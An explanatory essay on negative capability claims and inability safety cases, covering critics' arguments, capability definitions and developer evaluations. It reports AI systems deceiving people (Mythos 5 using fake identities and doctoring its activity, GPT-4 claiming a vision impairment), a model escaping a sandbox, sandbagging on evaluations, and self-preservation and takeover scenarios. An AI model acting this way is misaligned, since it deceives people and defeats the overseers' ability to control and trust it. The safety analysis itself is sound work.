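# Negative capability claims in AI safety arguments and how to test them

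## What a negative capability claim is and what it must do in a safety argument

A negative capability claim is a statement that an AI system lacks some ability or attribute, for example that it cannot plan, has no goals, or could not carry out a cyberattack. In AI safety, people usually make these claims to argue that some harm is unlikely. Critics and policymakers do this in public debate, and AI developers do it in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

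Take the argument "this system has no goals, so it cannot turn against us". It sounds like one observation and one short inference, but it needs three premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Absence: the system has no goals.
2. Necessity: a system without goals could not turn against people.
3. Persistence: the system will go on having no goals for as long as it is in use, however anyone modifies it.

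Therefore the risk that this system turns against people is low.

People tend to state only the absence premise, although the other two are just as open to doubt. Absence depends on what one system is like today, necessity on how the harm comes about, and persistence on what developers, customers and thieves will do to the system later. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure that all three are true. If any premise is false, the system may still be safe, but this argument does not show that it is.

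### Language models and agents

Most current claims of this kind concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build them in stages, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe for students. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. For a text u₀, …, uₙ the quantity to maximise is

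Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where k is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account and Θ stands for the parameters. To write, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Nothing in the formula mentions goals or a world, which is much of the reason that absence premises about language models look obvious.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. They also train it on human judgements about which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers directly.

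Here, an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser, stores notes and repeatedly feeds the results back to the model, without a person steering each step.

Each premise can fail. The absence premise is false, for example, in the argument that a next-token predictor cannot plan at all because it looks only one token ahead. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that contradicts this premise. As the model composed rhyming couplets, researchers found candidate rhyme words active inside it at the end of the first line, before it had produced any of the second. When they suppressed the word or substituted another, the second line changed. The model planned over only one line of verse, so this is a modest ability.

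A test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute casts doubt on the necessity premise. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the test, in which the institute gave Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, a goal in a cybersecurity exercise. To pursue it, the model created several fake identities and tried to trick a human software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Because the institute supplied the goal, a critic may be right that the model had no goals of its own, but that would not protect the maintainer.

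A negative capability claim can stop being true even if the model doesn't change. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how language models had failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably once explicit reasoning and verification steps were added. The claim that "the model cannot coordinate" would have been accurate for the model alone but wrong for the system people later built with it.

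Authors seldom state a necessity premise outright, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) does. It divides agency into three "pillars", including goal-directedness, and claims that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of lost human control. If so, removing any one pillar would address most of those risks. The paper also notes that people can use even an untuned language model in a goal-directed way by writing goals into its input. A safety argument based on removing goal-directedness therefore depends mostly on persistence, that is, on keeping it removed.

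### Attributes, skills and propensities

The claim that a system "lacks X" can mean that it lacks an attribute (goals, agency, a world model), a skill (it could not carry out a cyberattack if directed to), or a propensity (it would not carry one out, even if it could). Each claim needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to support another.

Test scores alone reveal little about whether a system has an attribute such as a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table of move sequences could perfectly predict the next board in tic-tac-toe, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. Researchers can get better evidence by examining the system's internals. They can train a probe, a simple predictor that reads some quantity from the model's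 internal activations, and they can change those activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. They can also alter the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts or fails. A search that finds nothing is evidence only against the forms of the attribute that researchers looked for.

Evidence that a model lacks a capability has to come from people who tried hard to make it succeed, using varied prompts, tools, repeated attempts and perhaps further training. Even then, it is hard to infer that the capability is absent. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its open questions how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input. The claim must also be about the right subject, which may be people using the model rather than the model alone. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What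 is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that a model might be unable to create malware while inexperienced programmers can create it with the model's help. If the harm at issue is novices creating malware, the finding about the model alone is irrelevant.

A system's propensity for a behavior is how often it does it in settings like those of real use. If a model refuses a thousand requests for malware, that is decent evidence about its propensity under such requests but almost none about its ability to write malware. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about hate speech. After training on human feedback, models produce it in far fewer settings, but light fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt brings it back. They interpret this as the training making attempts rarer without removing the ability. So an argument that rests on propensity needs a strong persistence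 premise, and the ease of undoing the training is direct evidence against that premise.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics the distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argued that comparisons between people and machines had neglected this distinction. Counting failures alone cannot distinguish a lack of competence from an error in performance. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but knows how to conjugate the verb, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

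One of Firestone's examples from psychology shows how to tell a lack of knowledge from a failure to show it. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands, so the dropping doesn't establish that they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated unsupported. The babies stared measurably longer at the floating objects, which showed that they did know something about gravity.

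The opposite result came from a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees who grow up around English do not learn to speak it, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers had Nim raised in a human household and taught him American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone suggests that we may feel safer concluding from this result that the competence is missing.

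Nim's case is a decent template for a negative capability claim. Somebody identified the most likely cause of the failure other than a lack of ability and removed it, and the failure remained. The conclusion could still be wrong if the failure had another cause that nobody considered.

A language model can fail a test for many reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible completions show the relevant competence. Experimenters also often give human subjects instructions and practice trials but give the models neither. People read human traits into machines too readily, but they also dismiss abilities that do not take a recognisably human form. In an argument for low risk, dismissing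 an ability is the dangerous error, because it leads to a false claim that the model cannot do something.

### What it means to say that a model can do something

Harding and Sharadin turn the distinction into a definition. They start with a crude test in which a model has an ability if it succeeds at a given task. One success might be luck, so they require reliable success over many tasks. Reliable failure might be caused by the prompt, so they let the tester vary background conditions such as the prompt and the way of sampling answers. The resulting definition, which they think most practitioners already hold, is that a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably does X.

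They find this too generous. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition. Similarly, someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are Ming and which are forgeries can sort them perfectly without being any good at detecting forgeries. To rule out such cases, they add a conditional, based on an old philosophical idea that people can do something if they would do it if they tried. On their account, a model can do X when, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X if its output is best explained as directed at X. "Trying" here doesn't imply that the model has a will or a mind.

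They also offer a behavioural check for whether the model is attempting the task. Its output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task (replacing 23 with 24 in "23 + 34") and stay the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant (rewording "23 + 34" as "the sum of 23 and 34"). The evaluator discards every output that fails the check and measures success on the rest.

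A claim that a model cannot do a task means that no set of conditions would let it succeed, including prompts and methods nobody has tried yet, whereas a claim that it can requires only one favourable set. The calculation also excludes refusals. A model that refuses to write malware has not attempted it, so the evaluator discards that output, and a model that refuses nearly everything leaves almost nothing to measure. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* treats it as an open question how an evaluator can tell a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but did not use it.

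The definition has a known problem with training so effective that no prompt could ever produce an attempt at hate speech. It seems natural to say that such training removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of the model. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require that some action leading to X be practically available, which for a language model means that it assigns such outputs an appreciable probability. They treat the case as hypothetical because clever prompts did get past the training they knew of.

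Their account also complicates persistence, because it identifies a model by its architecture and parameters. Fine-tuning therefore produces a different model, and a finding of inability does not automatically carry over to it. They add that if very little fine-tuning brings out an ability, the original model probably had it already. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes how this can happen. Fine-tuning may leave a capability from pretraining in place and add a "wrapper", as the paper calls it, around it. When the researchers removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, performance on the original task came back.

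### Weak and strong senses of goal, agency and world model

Anyone who claims that a system lacks an attribute has to say how much would count as having it. "Goal", "agency" and "world model" can each be defined in ways that range from undemanding to very demanding. A more demanding definition makes it easier to show that the system lacks the attribute but harder to show that the harm requires it. An argument can therefore go wrong by showing absence under a demanding definition when the conclusion requires absence under a less demanding one.

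*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a spectrum of goal-directedness with a thermostat at one end. Towards the other end is the utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores best on a particular measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. For many such measures, it would have reason to seize control of anything useful. Somewhere in between is a machine built from a huge number of if-then reflexes, which reliably tidies a house but never looks for new ways to do it. Grace uses the spectrum to question the case for AI risk, because commercial pressure might favour only the milder sorts of goal-directedness, while the catastrophe needs something close to the extreme sort. A safety argument can also confuse these sorts, by treating evidence that a system is not a utility maximiser as evidence that it lacks the milder sorts too. It is easy to show that a system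 is not a utility maximiser because, as Grace notes, nothing physical is one, since the computation is intractable. But humans are not utility maximisers either, and they do a great deal of harm.

Researchers have disagreed about what counts as an agent since at least 1994, when *A Stronger Notion of Agency* distinguished those who described agents in terms of belief, intention and obligation from those who required only a program that ran and reacted on its own. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply an even stricter standard, drawn from theories that tie mind to living bodies. An autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

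*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "agency" for observable behaviour that keeps steering towards a target despite obstacles. A chess program has agency in this sense, whether or not it "wants" to win. Even if Barandiaran and Almendros are right, the Mythos 5 episode needed only this sort of agency, not a system that produces itself or invents its own norms. Nor do they present their view as reassuring. They warn that deflationary views of language models overlook what these systems can really do, including the risk they pose to society.

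*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a middle position on what counts as agency. It rules out thermostats and balls rolling downhill, and requires something close to planning with a model of the world, which it treats as a matter of degree. It also notes that one could discuss AI systems that cause catastrophes without using the concept of agency at all. Anyone defending an absence premise can usefully try this by replacing "agency" with a description of the behaviour that would cause the damage. If the argument then fails, it depended on the word "agency".

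"World model" is no more settled; *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition. Li and colleagues offer a deliberately minimal one. Let α be the process by which the world produces the network's input (a camera, for instance), and let f₁ be the part of the network that turns the input into internal activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g that reads a simplified description of the world, φ, from them:

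φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, φ reduces it to the robot's position on a floor plan, and g recovers that position from the activations. Both φ and g have to be simple, because a complex enough g could compute the position itself instead of reading it from the activations. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover the same description directly from the raw input. The definition does not require the ability to predict the results of an action, which is what reinforcement learning researchers usually want a world model for.

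For Van Duijn and colleagues, the strong sense also requires that the world model be coherent, forming one consistent picture rather than local fragments, that the system use it to produce its outputs, and that it support generalisation to new situations. They judge that the evidence mostly shows language models have world models in the weak sense, and that they could reach the strong sense where the training data cover a domain densely. The claim that a language model has no world model is therefore often defensible in the strong sense but often false in the weak one. An argument that a language model could not break into a computer network because it has no coherent picture of the world must still show that a break-in requires one, since an intruder may need only a correct idea of the next machine on the network.

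## How critics and policymakers have used the claim

Public claims about what AI lacks are often replies to warnings. Several of the claims below respond to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Critics replied that AI has no will of its own, that nobody knows how to build the systems Coxon fears, or that people can always switch AI off.

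### No goals of its own

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. One reason he gave, in the extract published in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, was that AI models are "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". An objective function is the quantity that training pushes a system to maximise. Sacks seems to have meant more loosely that people have to tell models what to aim at, because he went on to say that models need context and heavy prompting and that people must check the output.

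Sacks's remark counts against the fear of losing control only if AI can't escape human direction without setting its own objectives, and if models remain unable to set them. He didn't state the first premise, and he declined to assert the second, writing, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change". Most of his post was about competition. He wrote that five American companies were competing to build the best models, that no single firm had won, and that open-source models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. These are arguments against one company or system dominating everything, and they don't depend on what models can't do.

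The argument therefore depends mostly on the necessity premise, which is weak. The Mythos 5 test showed that a system can choose harmful means even if it never chooses its final aim. Persistence is also harder to defend for the open-source models that Sacks welcomed, because anyone can download and modify them, and the claim would have to hold for every modified copy.

The science writer Amanda Gefter made a much fuller case in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She wrote that today's systems show "no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires". Much of her support comes from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that traces thinking back to the way living things keep themselves alive. A cell must take in matter and energy from its surroundings while remaining separate from them. It does this by regulating what crosses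 its membrane, so some things around it are good for it and others bad. Nothing comparable is at stake for a language model, because no part of it falls apart when it produces the wrong words.

Gefter asked Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who helped develop the approach, what it would take for an AI to care about its survival. He said it would need a body, by which he meant parts that depend on one another and on the outside world, with nothing guaranteed, rather than a humanoid shape. His example was a robot whose skills fade without use but which can overheat when it uses them. If given a job, such a robot might ask to do it tomorrow instead.

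Her argument, written out, runs:

1. Absence: language models have no goals of their own and no will to survive.
2. Necessity: an AI would trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown only if it had such a will.
3. Persistence: models will not acquire one as long as they lack the organisation of a living body.

Gefter supports the third premise more fully than most critics do. The enactive theory, if one accepts it, explains why more training of the same kind would not produce a will to live. Her essay also contains the beginnings of a commercial reason. A machine that cared about itself would have moods and would not work round the clock, so it would make a poor product.

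The problem is the second premise. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has argued that self-preservation can arise as a subgoal, because a system has to keep running to achieve its other goals. Gefter replies that on the enactive view, self-preservation has to be the core goal rather than a subgoal. That may be true of *caring* about survival. But a chess program defends its king without caring about it, and a program with a task to finish could defend its own running process in the same way.

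Gefter sees no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and destroy us to avoid shutdown, but makes an exception: "Unless, of course, we tell them to". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told her that if people let these systems loose with access to their bank accounts, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects". So the essay supports the fairly narrow conclusion that today's models will not turn on people out of a spontaneous wish to live.

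It opens with a story that the other side had been using. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, failed to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. In his telling, the model then asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people.

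Gefter called the story "wildly misleading" because researchers at the Alignment Research Center had run the experiment and guided the model. Four days after publication, Quanta corrected her account because it had misdescribed how they guided it. How much help GPT-4 had matters a great deal for judging whether it formed its own plan, but much less for judging whether a model can help deceive someone, because the worker got a false answer regardless of who first thought of hiring one.

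### Not intelligent enough

Other critics say that AI lacks the intelligence the extinction scenarios call for. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes one such scenario, "AI 2027", a forecast co-written by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people think it is safe, brings them great prosperity, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker has doubted stories like this since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called most of them "preposterous", though he accepts that AI has real dangers.

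Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The absence premise is that no AI has unlimited problem-solving power. The persistence premise, that this will remain true, needs no separate argument because Pinker's claim covers every possible system. I think few people would dispute either premise.

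The necessity premise, that a system would have to know everything, is the doubtful one. To carry out the plot of "AI 2027", a system would need to know only enough about biology and about the people watching it.

Alexander makes roughly this reply in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). His argument needs only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually pass humans. He adds that abilities have tended to rise together. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either.

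Alexander goes through Pinker's record. In 2022 he and Pinker debated simple sums that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Pinker guessed that larger models would not get past such failures, but Alexander expected that they would, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander could cite an internal OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

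In these examples, the absence premise was true when Pinker relied on it, but the absence did not last. His 2023 remark was about the speed of progress, though, and a model that can do sums still has to learn about the world by observing it. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually. He says only that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this just short of human ability.

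The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport relies almost entirely on the persistence premise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written the day after the Anthropic researchers' warnings, he says of superintelligent machines, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He argues that they may be impossible, and that if they are possible, they are many technical innovations away and larger language models would not be nearly enough. His necessity premise is that only a system too capable to control could wipe out humanity, which is how he understands the researchers' fear.

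The AI companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. But an old idea can still come true, and this was where his argument most needed evidence. One reader instead challenged the necessity premise, commenting under the post that large swarms of ordinary agents could, without superintelligence, exploit security flaws faster than people could fix them.

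In its February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee handled persistence more carefully by putting dates on it. The committee considered it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten. Readers therefore know when to reassess the forecast, and the first period ends in February 2027. The committee also warned that there were no indicators to give notice of a rapid and uncontrollable rise in capabilities, which is a serious gap in an argument that depends on people noticing when the absence premise stops being true.

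### Dependence on people

Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the most sweeping claim. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls artificial general intelligence an illusion. A summary of his earlier paper from his own institute, the Internet Governance Project (2024), lists three fallacies behind the extinction scenarios. People suppose that a machine could have human-like general intelligence, attribute human-like goals, desires and a motive for self-preservation to machines, and assume too much about what superior calculating power can achieve. A news article by Malone about the journal paper adds that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own.

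Mueller's argument has an advantage over the others because it names several things that AI lacks. If extinction required all of them, the absence of any one would prevent it, and a critic would have to show that AI has every one. But the argument then needs a separate premise for each, stating that extinction requires it. The premise about goals has the same weakness as Gefter's argument. The premise about physical action depends on the words "on its own". In the TaskRabbit test, a person did for GPT-4 what it could not do itself, and a system with money and an internet connection could hire more people.

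The argument is paired with a proposal for focused rules instead of one giant AI law. Doctors would regulate medical AI, and lawyers would handle AI and copyright. This makes sense for harms that fall within one profession, but it is less clear who would regulate a general-purpose model that can attack computer networks in any sector.

The science writer Philip Ball stresses a different kind of dependence, that of the AI on its operators. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he discusses the OpenAI model that got out of a sealed test environment that summer and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models. Coxon had cited this episode when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction. Ball answers that the AI was not out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time, "had they been paying attention".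 He cites Mitchell's observation that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

Used as an argument against extinction risk, this claim rests on three premises: the model could not prevent its operators from switching it off, only a system that could do so could permanently escape human control, and future systems will be no more able to. Ball is right that an incident of this sort does not show that a machine is unstoppable. Yet the model's inability to resist shutdown did not protect Hugging Face, because nobody switched it off in time. The words "had they been paying attention" make the claim depend on the operators as well as the model, and the operators were not paying attention that day.

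Ball would probably not object, since his complaint is that saying a machine has "gone rogue" excuses the company. He wants urgent legislation against harms including fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child sexual abuse material.

### Doubts about the people giving the warnings

Some critics object to the warnings about AI without relying on a claim that it lacks some capability. Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is.

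This is a reason to give less weight to what Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton say, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. Anyone who wants to show that the risk is low has to investigate it directly.

A harsher version holds that the companies do not believe their own warnings. Gefter calls the stories of scheming AI "marketing copy". Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), describes three variants, in which the companies want to make their products look powerful, distract from present harms, or get governments to shut out smaller competitors. He replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

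The survey is decent evidence against a corporate plot, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right. Ball's criticism still applies, because he thinks many of the people giving the warnings are sincere but mistaken.

### The same premise with opposite conclusions

Newport denies that AI companies can build superintelligence, but he still calls for intervention. He thinks their belief in it makes them reckless, and he blames that belief for the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI was chasing a good score on a hacking test. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Someone who quoted only his denial could use it to argue against intervention.

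Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that language models lack a world model. He has concluded from this that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. He has also concluded that agents built on language models are unsafe, because they cannot foresee the consequences of their actions. In a separate technical argument, he claims that language models' errors compound as they write.

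The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different harms. A takeover would presumably require long and accurate planning, so a system without a world model would fail at it because it could not predict the results of its actions. The same inability makes the system more likely to delete the wrong database, which requires no planning.

Evidence that language models have usable world models would therefore remove LeCun's reason for dismissing a takeover, but also weaken his reason for expecting agents to blunder.

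## How AI developers have used inability arguments

Developers use negative capability claims to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. The most developed version of such a claim is an inability argument, which can form all or part of a safety case. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail already write safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect an AI safety case to show that the estimated probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period of use is below a threshold, for example 0.1 per cent. To extend the period, regulators would have to reassess the case.

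Clymer and colleagues compare the possible safety arguments to reasons for thinking a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control) or may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of security may say the diamond is secure (deference). They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI became more powerful. In March 2024 they thought the infant was a fair comparison, and described the systems of the time as "utterly incapable" of causing the outcomes they had in mind.

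An inability argument is supposed to hold even if the developer removes every safeguard and publishes the model for anyone to download. An argument that relies on safeguards to prevent harm is a control argument.

### The argument step by step

In outline, the developer has to establish six things:

1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways to cause harm, has listed the routes that users or the system could take if nothing restricted them.
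2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a system must be able to do if it is to follow those routes.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them, for instance on human demonstrations.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability if the system has it.
5. The system will go on failing while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
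6. The red team is nearly as good at finding routes to harm as the users and the system itself.

Clymer and colleagues give three illustrations of how to get from a harm to a proxy task.

| Harm | Route | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a biological weapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Get more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development right |
| The system gains destructive power by itself | It earns money and copies itself across the internet | Use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a site for hiring online workers |
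| The system steals a more powerful and untrustworthy model | It breaks into the developer's servers | Spot weaknesses in a login system, given the relevant information |

Inability arguments based on proxy tasks assume that a system must be able to do the task to cause the harm. For example, a system that cannot open an online account presumably cannot run a business and spread across the internet. Opening an account, however, is little evidence that a system could do the rest. Easy tasks are therefore the best proxies for ruling out a harm, but improving models also pass them soonest. The developer then needs a harder proxy, and it is less obvious that the harm requires a harder task.

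Steps 3 and 4 support the premise that the model lacks the ability. Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability, for example because there are too few demonstrations, and Clymer and colleagues say the method's assumptions are poorly understood.

Showing that a model will remain unable to do a dangerous task takes the most work. The model might pick up missing steps from conversations with biology professors, or somebody might write a better harness for it. A developer can keep testing after release and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but this only works if nobody has stolen or downloaded the parameters. Otherwise the developer needs a margin of safety, which it can measure by giving the model easier versions of the task and seeing how difficult a version it can complete. GPT-2, for example, was so weak that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even for GPT-2, Clymer and colleagues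 found it hard to rule out every later improvement in harnesses.

They rate the inability argument as potentially strong but poorly suited to more capable systems. An AI that could do half of the economy's cognitive work could probably also do some of the dangerous things, such as earn enough online to pay for its own copies. A developer that succeeds commercially will therefore eventually be unable to rely on the argument.

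### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument in detail for one kind of harm. It separates a developer's claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The safety case's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is divided into a claim about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Developers can't test a model on attacks nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks they have to show that they will monitor for them, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

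For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues apply the template to one of them. The attacker has some technical background but no security expertise, and wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that its model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.

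The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To learn what score would be worrying, the developer ideally has non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search. It then tests the model working alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as an assistant to human participants. The argument ultimately rests on a specific result, such as that the model did not beat the apprentices' score at finding weaknesses.

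The developer also has to argue that the result does not understate what the model can do. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The evidence includes records of the prompts and tools the evaluators tried, transcripts for outsiders to review, and fine-tuning results.

The template saves effort by covering only the easiest risk models. If an AI model cannot help a non-expert with a basic attack, it probably cannot help with a sophisticated one. This is sensible as long as tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. The template would miss the risk from a model that is poor at beginners' tasks but good at one specialised step of a sophisticated attack.

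Several of the defeaters concern people rather than models. Because the company wants to release the model, evaluators might choose tasks it does badly on. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. A hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the evaluators never saw. A company that has promised to withdraw a dangerous model will have strong commercial reasons to keep it available.

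Goemans and colleagues assume three claims without evidence. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The other two are that they have considered everything that makes a proxy task adequate and that they have covered all the main ways to underestimate a model. They think uncertainty about completeness may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases. They also treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities. This would matter a good deal, because if an argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

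The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute helped to write *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* and limited the template's scope from the start. The template states that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. If the threshold is a score of 80, a model that scores 10 is probably safe even if the test is fairly poor, but if the model scores 75, a small error in the test or in where the threshold was set could reverse the conclusion. More capable models are also more likely to be able to sandbag. The institute expected developers to add arguments about safeguards as results neared the threshold.

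### Ruling capabilities out

In 2025 the leading companies published test results alongside their models and concluded that the models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compared the results with the conclusions and objected mainly that the companies did not explain how the results led to the conclusions.

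OpenAI set its biology threshold at a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It said its models were "on the cusp" of this threshold but had not crossed it. For o3, it reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as close to saturation, meaning that scores had little room to rise, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why o3 was still below the threshold.

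Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published results for only six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its bioweapons threshold and repeatedly pointed out that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which might have exceeded that threshold. Stein-Perlman notes that a model weaker than a possibly dangerous one is not necessarily safe.

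The cybersecurity claims varied in strength. DeepMind's models scored low enough to suggest that they lacked the dangerous skills, although DeepMind gave no threshold. OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them. OpenAI also did not say what score would have been too high.

Stein-Perlman also gives examples, which the post admits are cherry-picked, of companies getting less out of their models than others could:

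- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable.
- DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts.
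- Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, and on one set the score went from 5 to 100 per cent.

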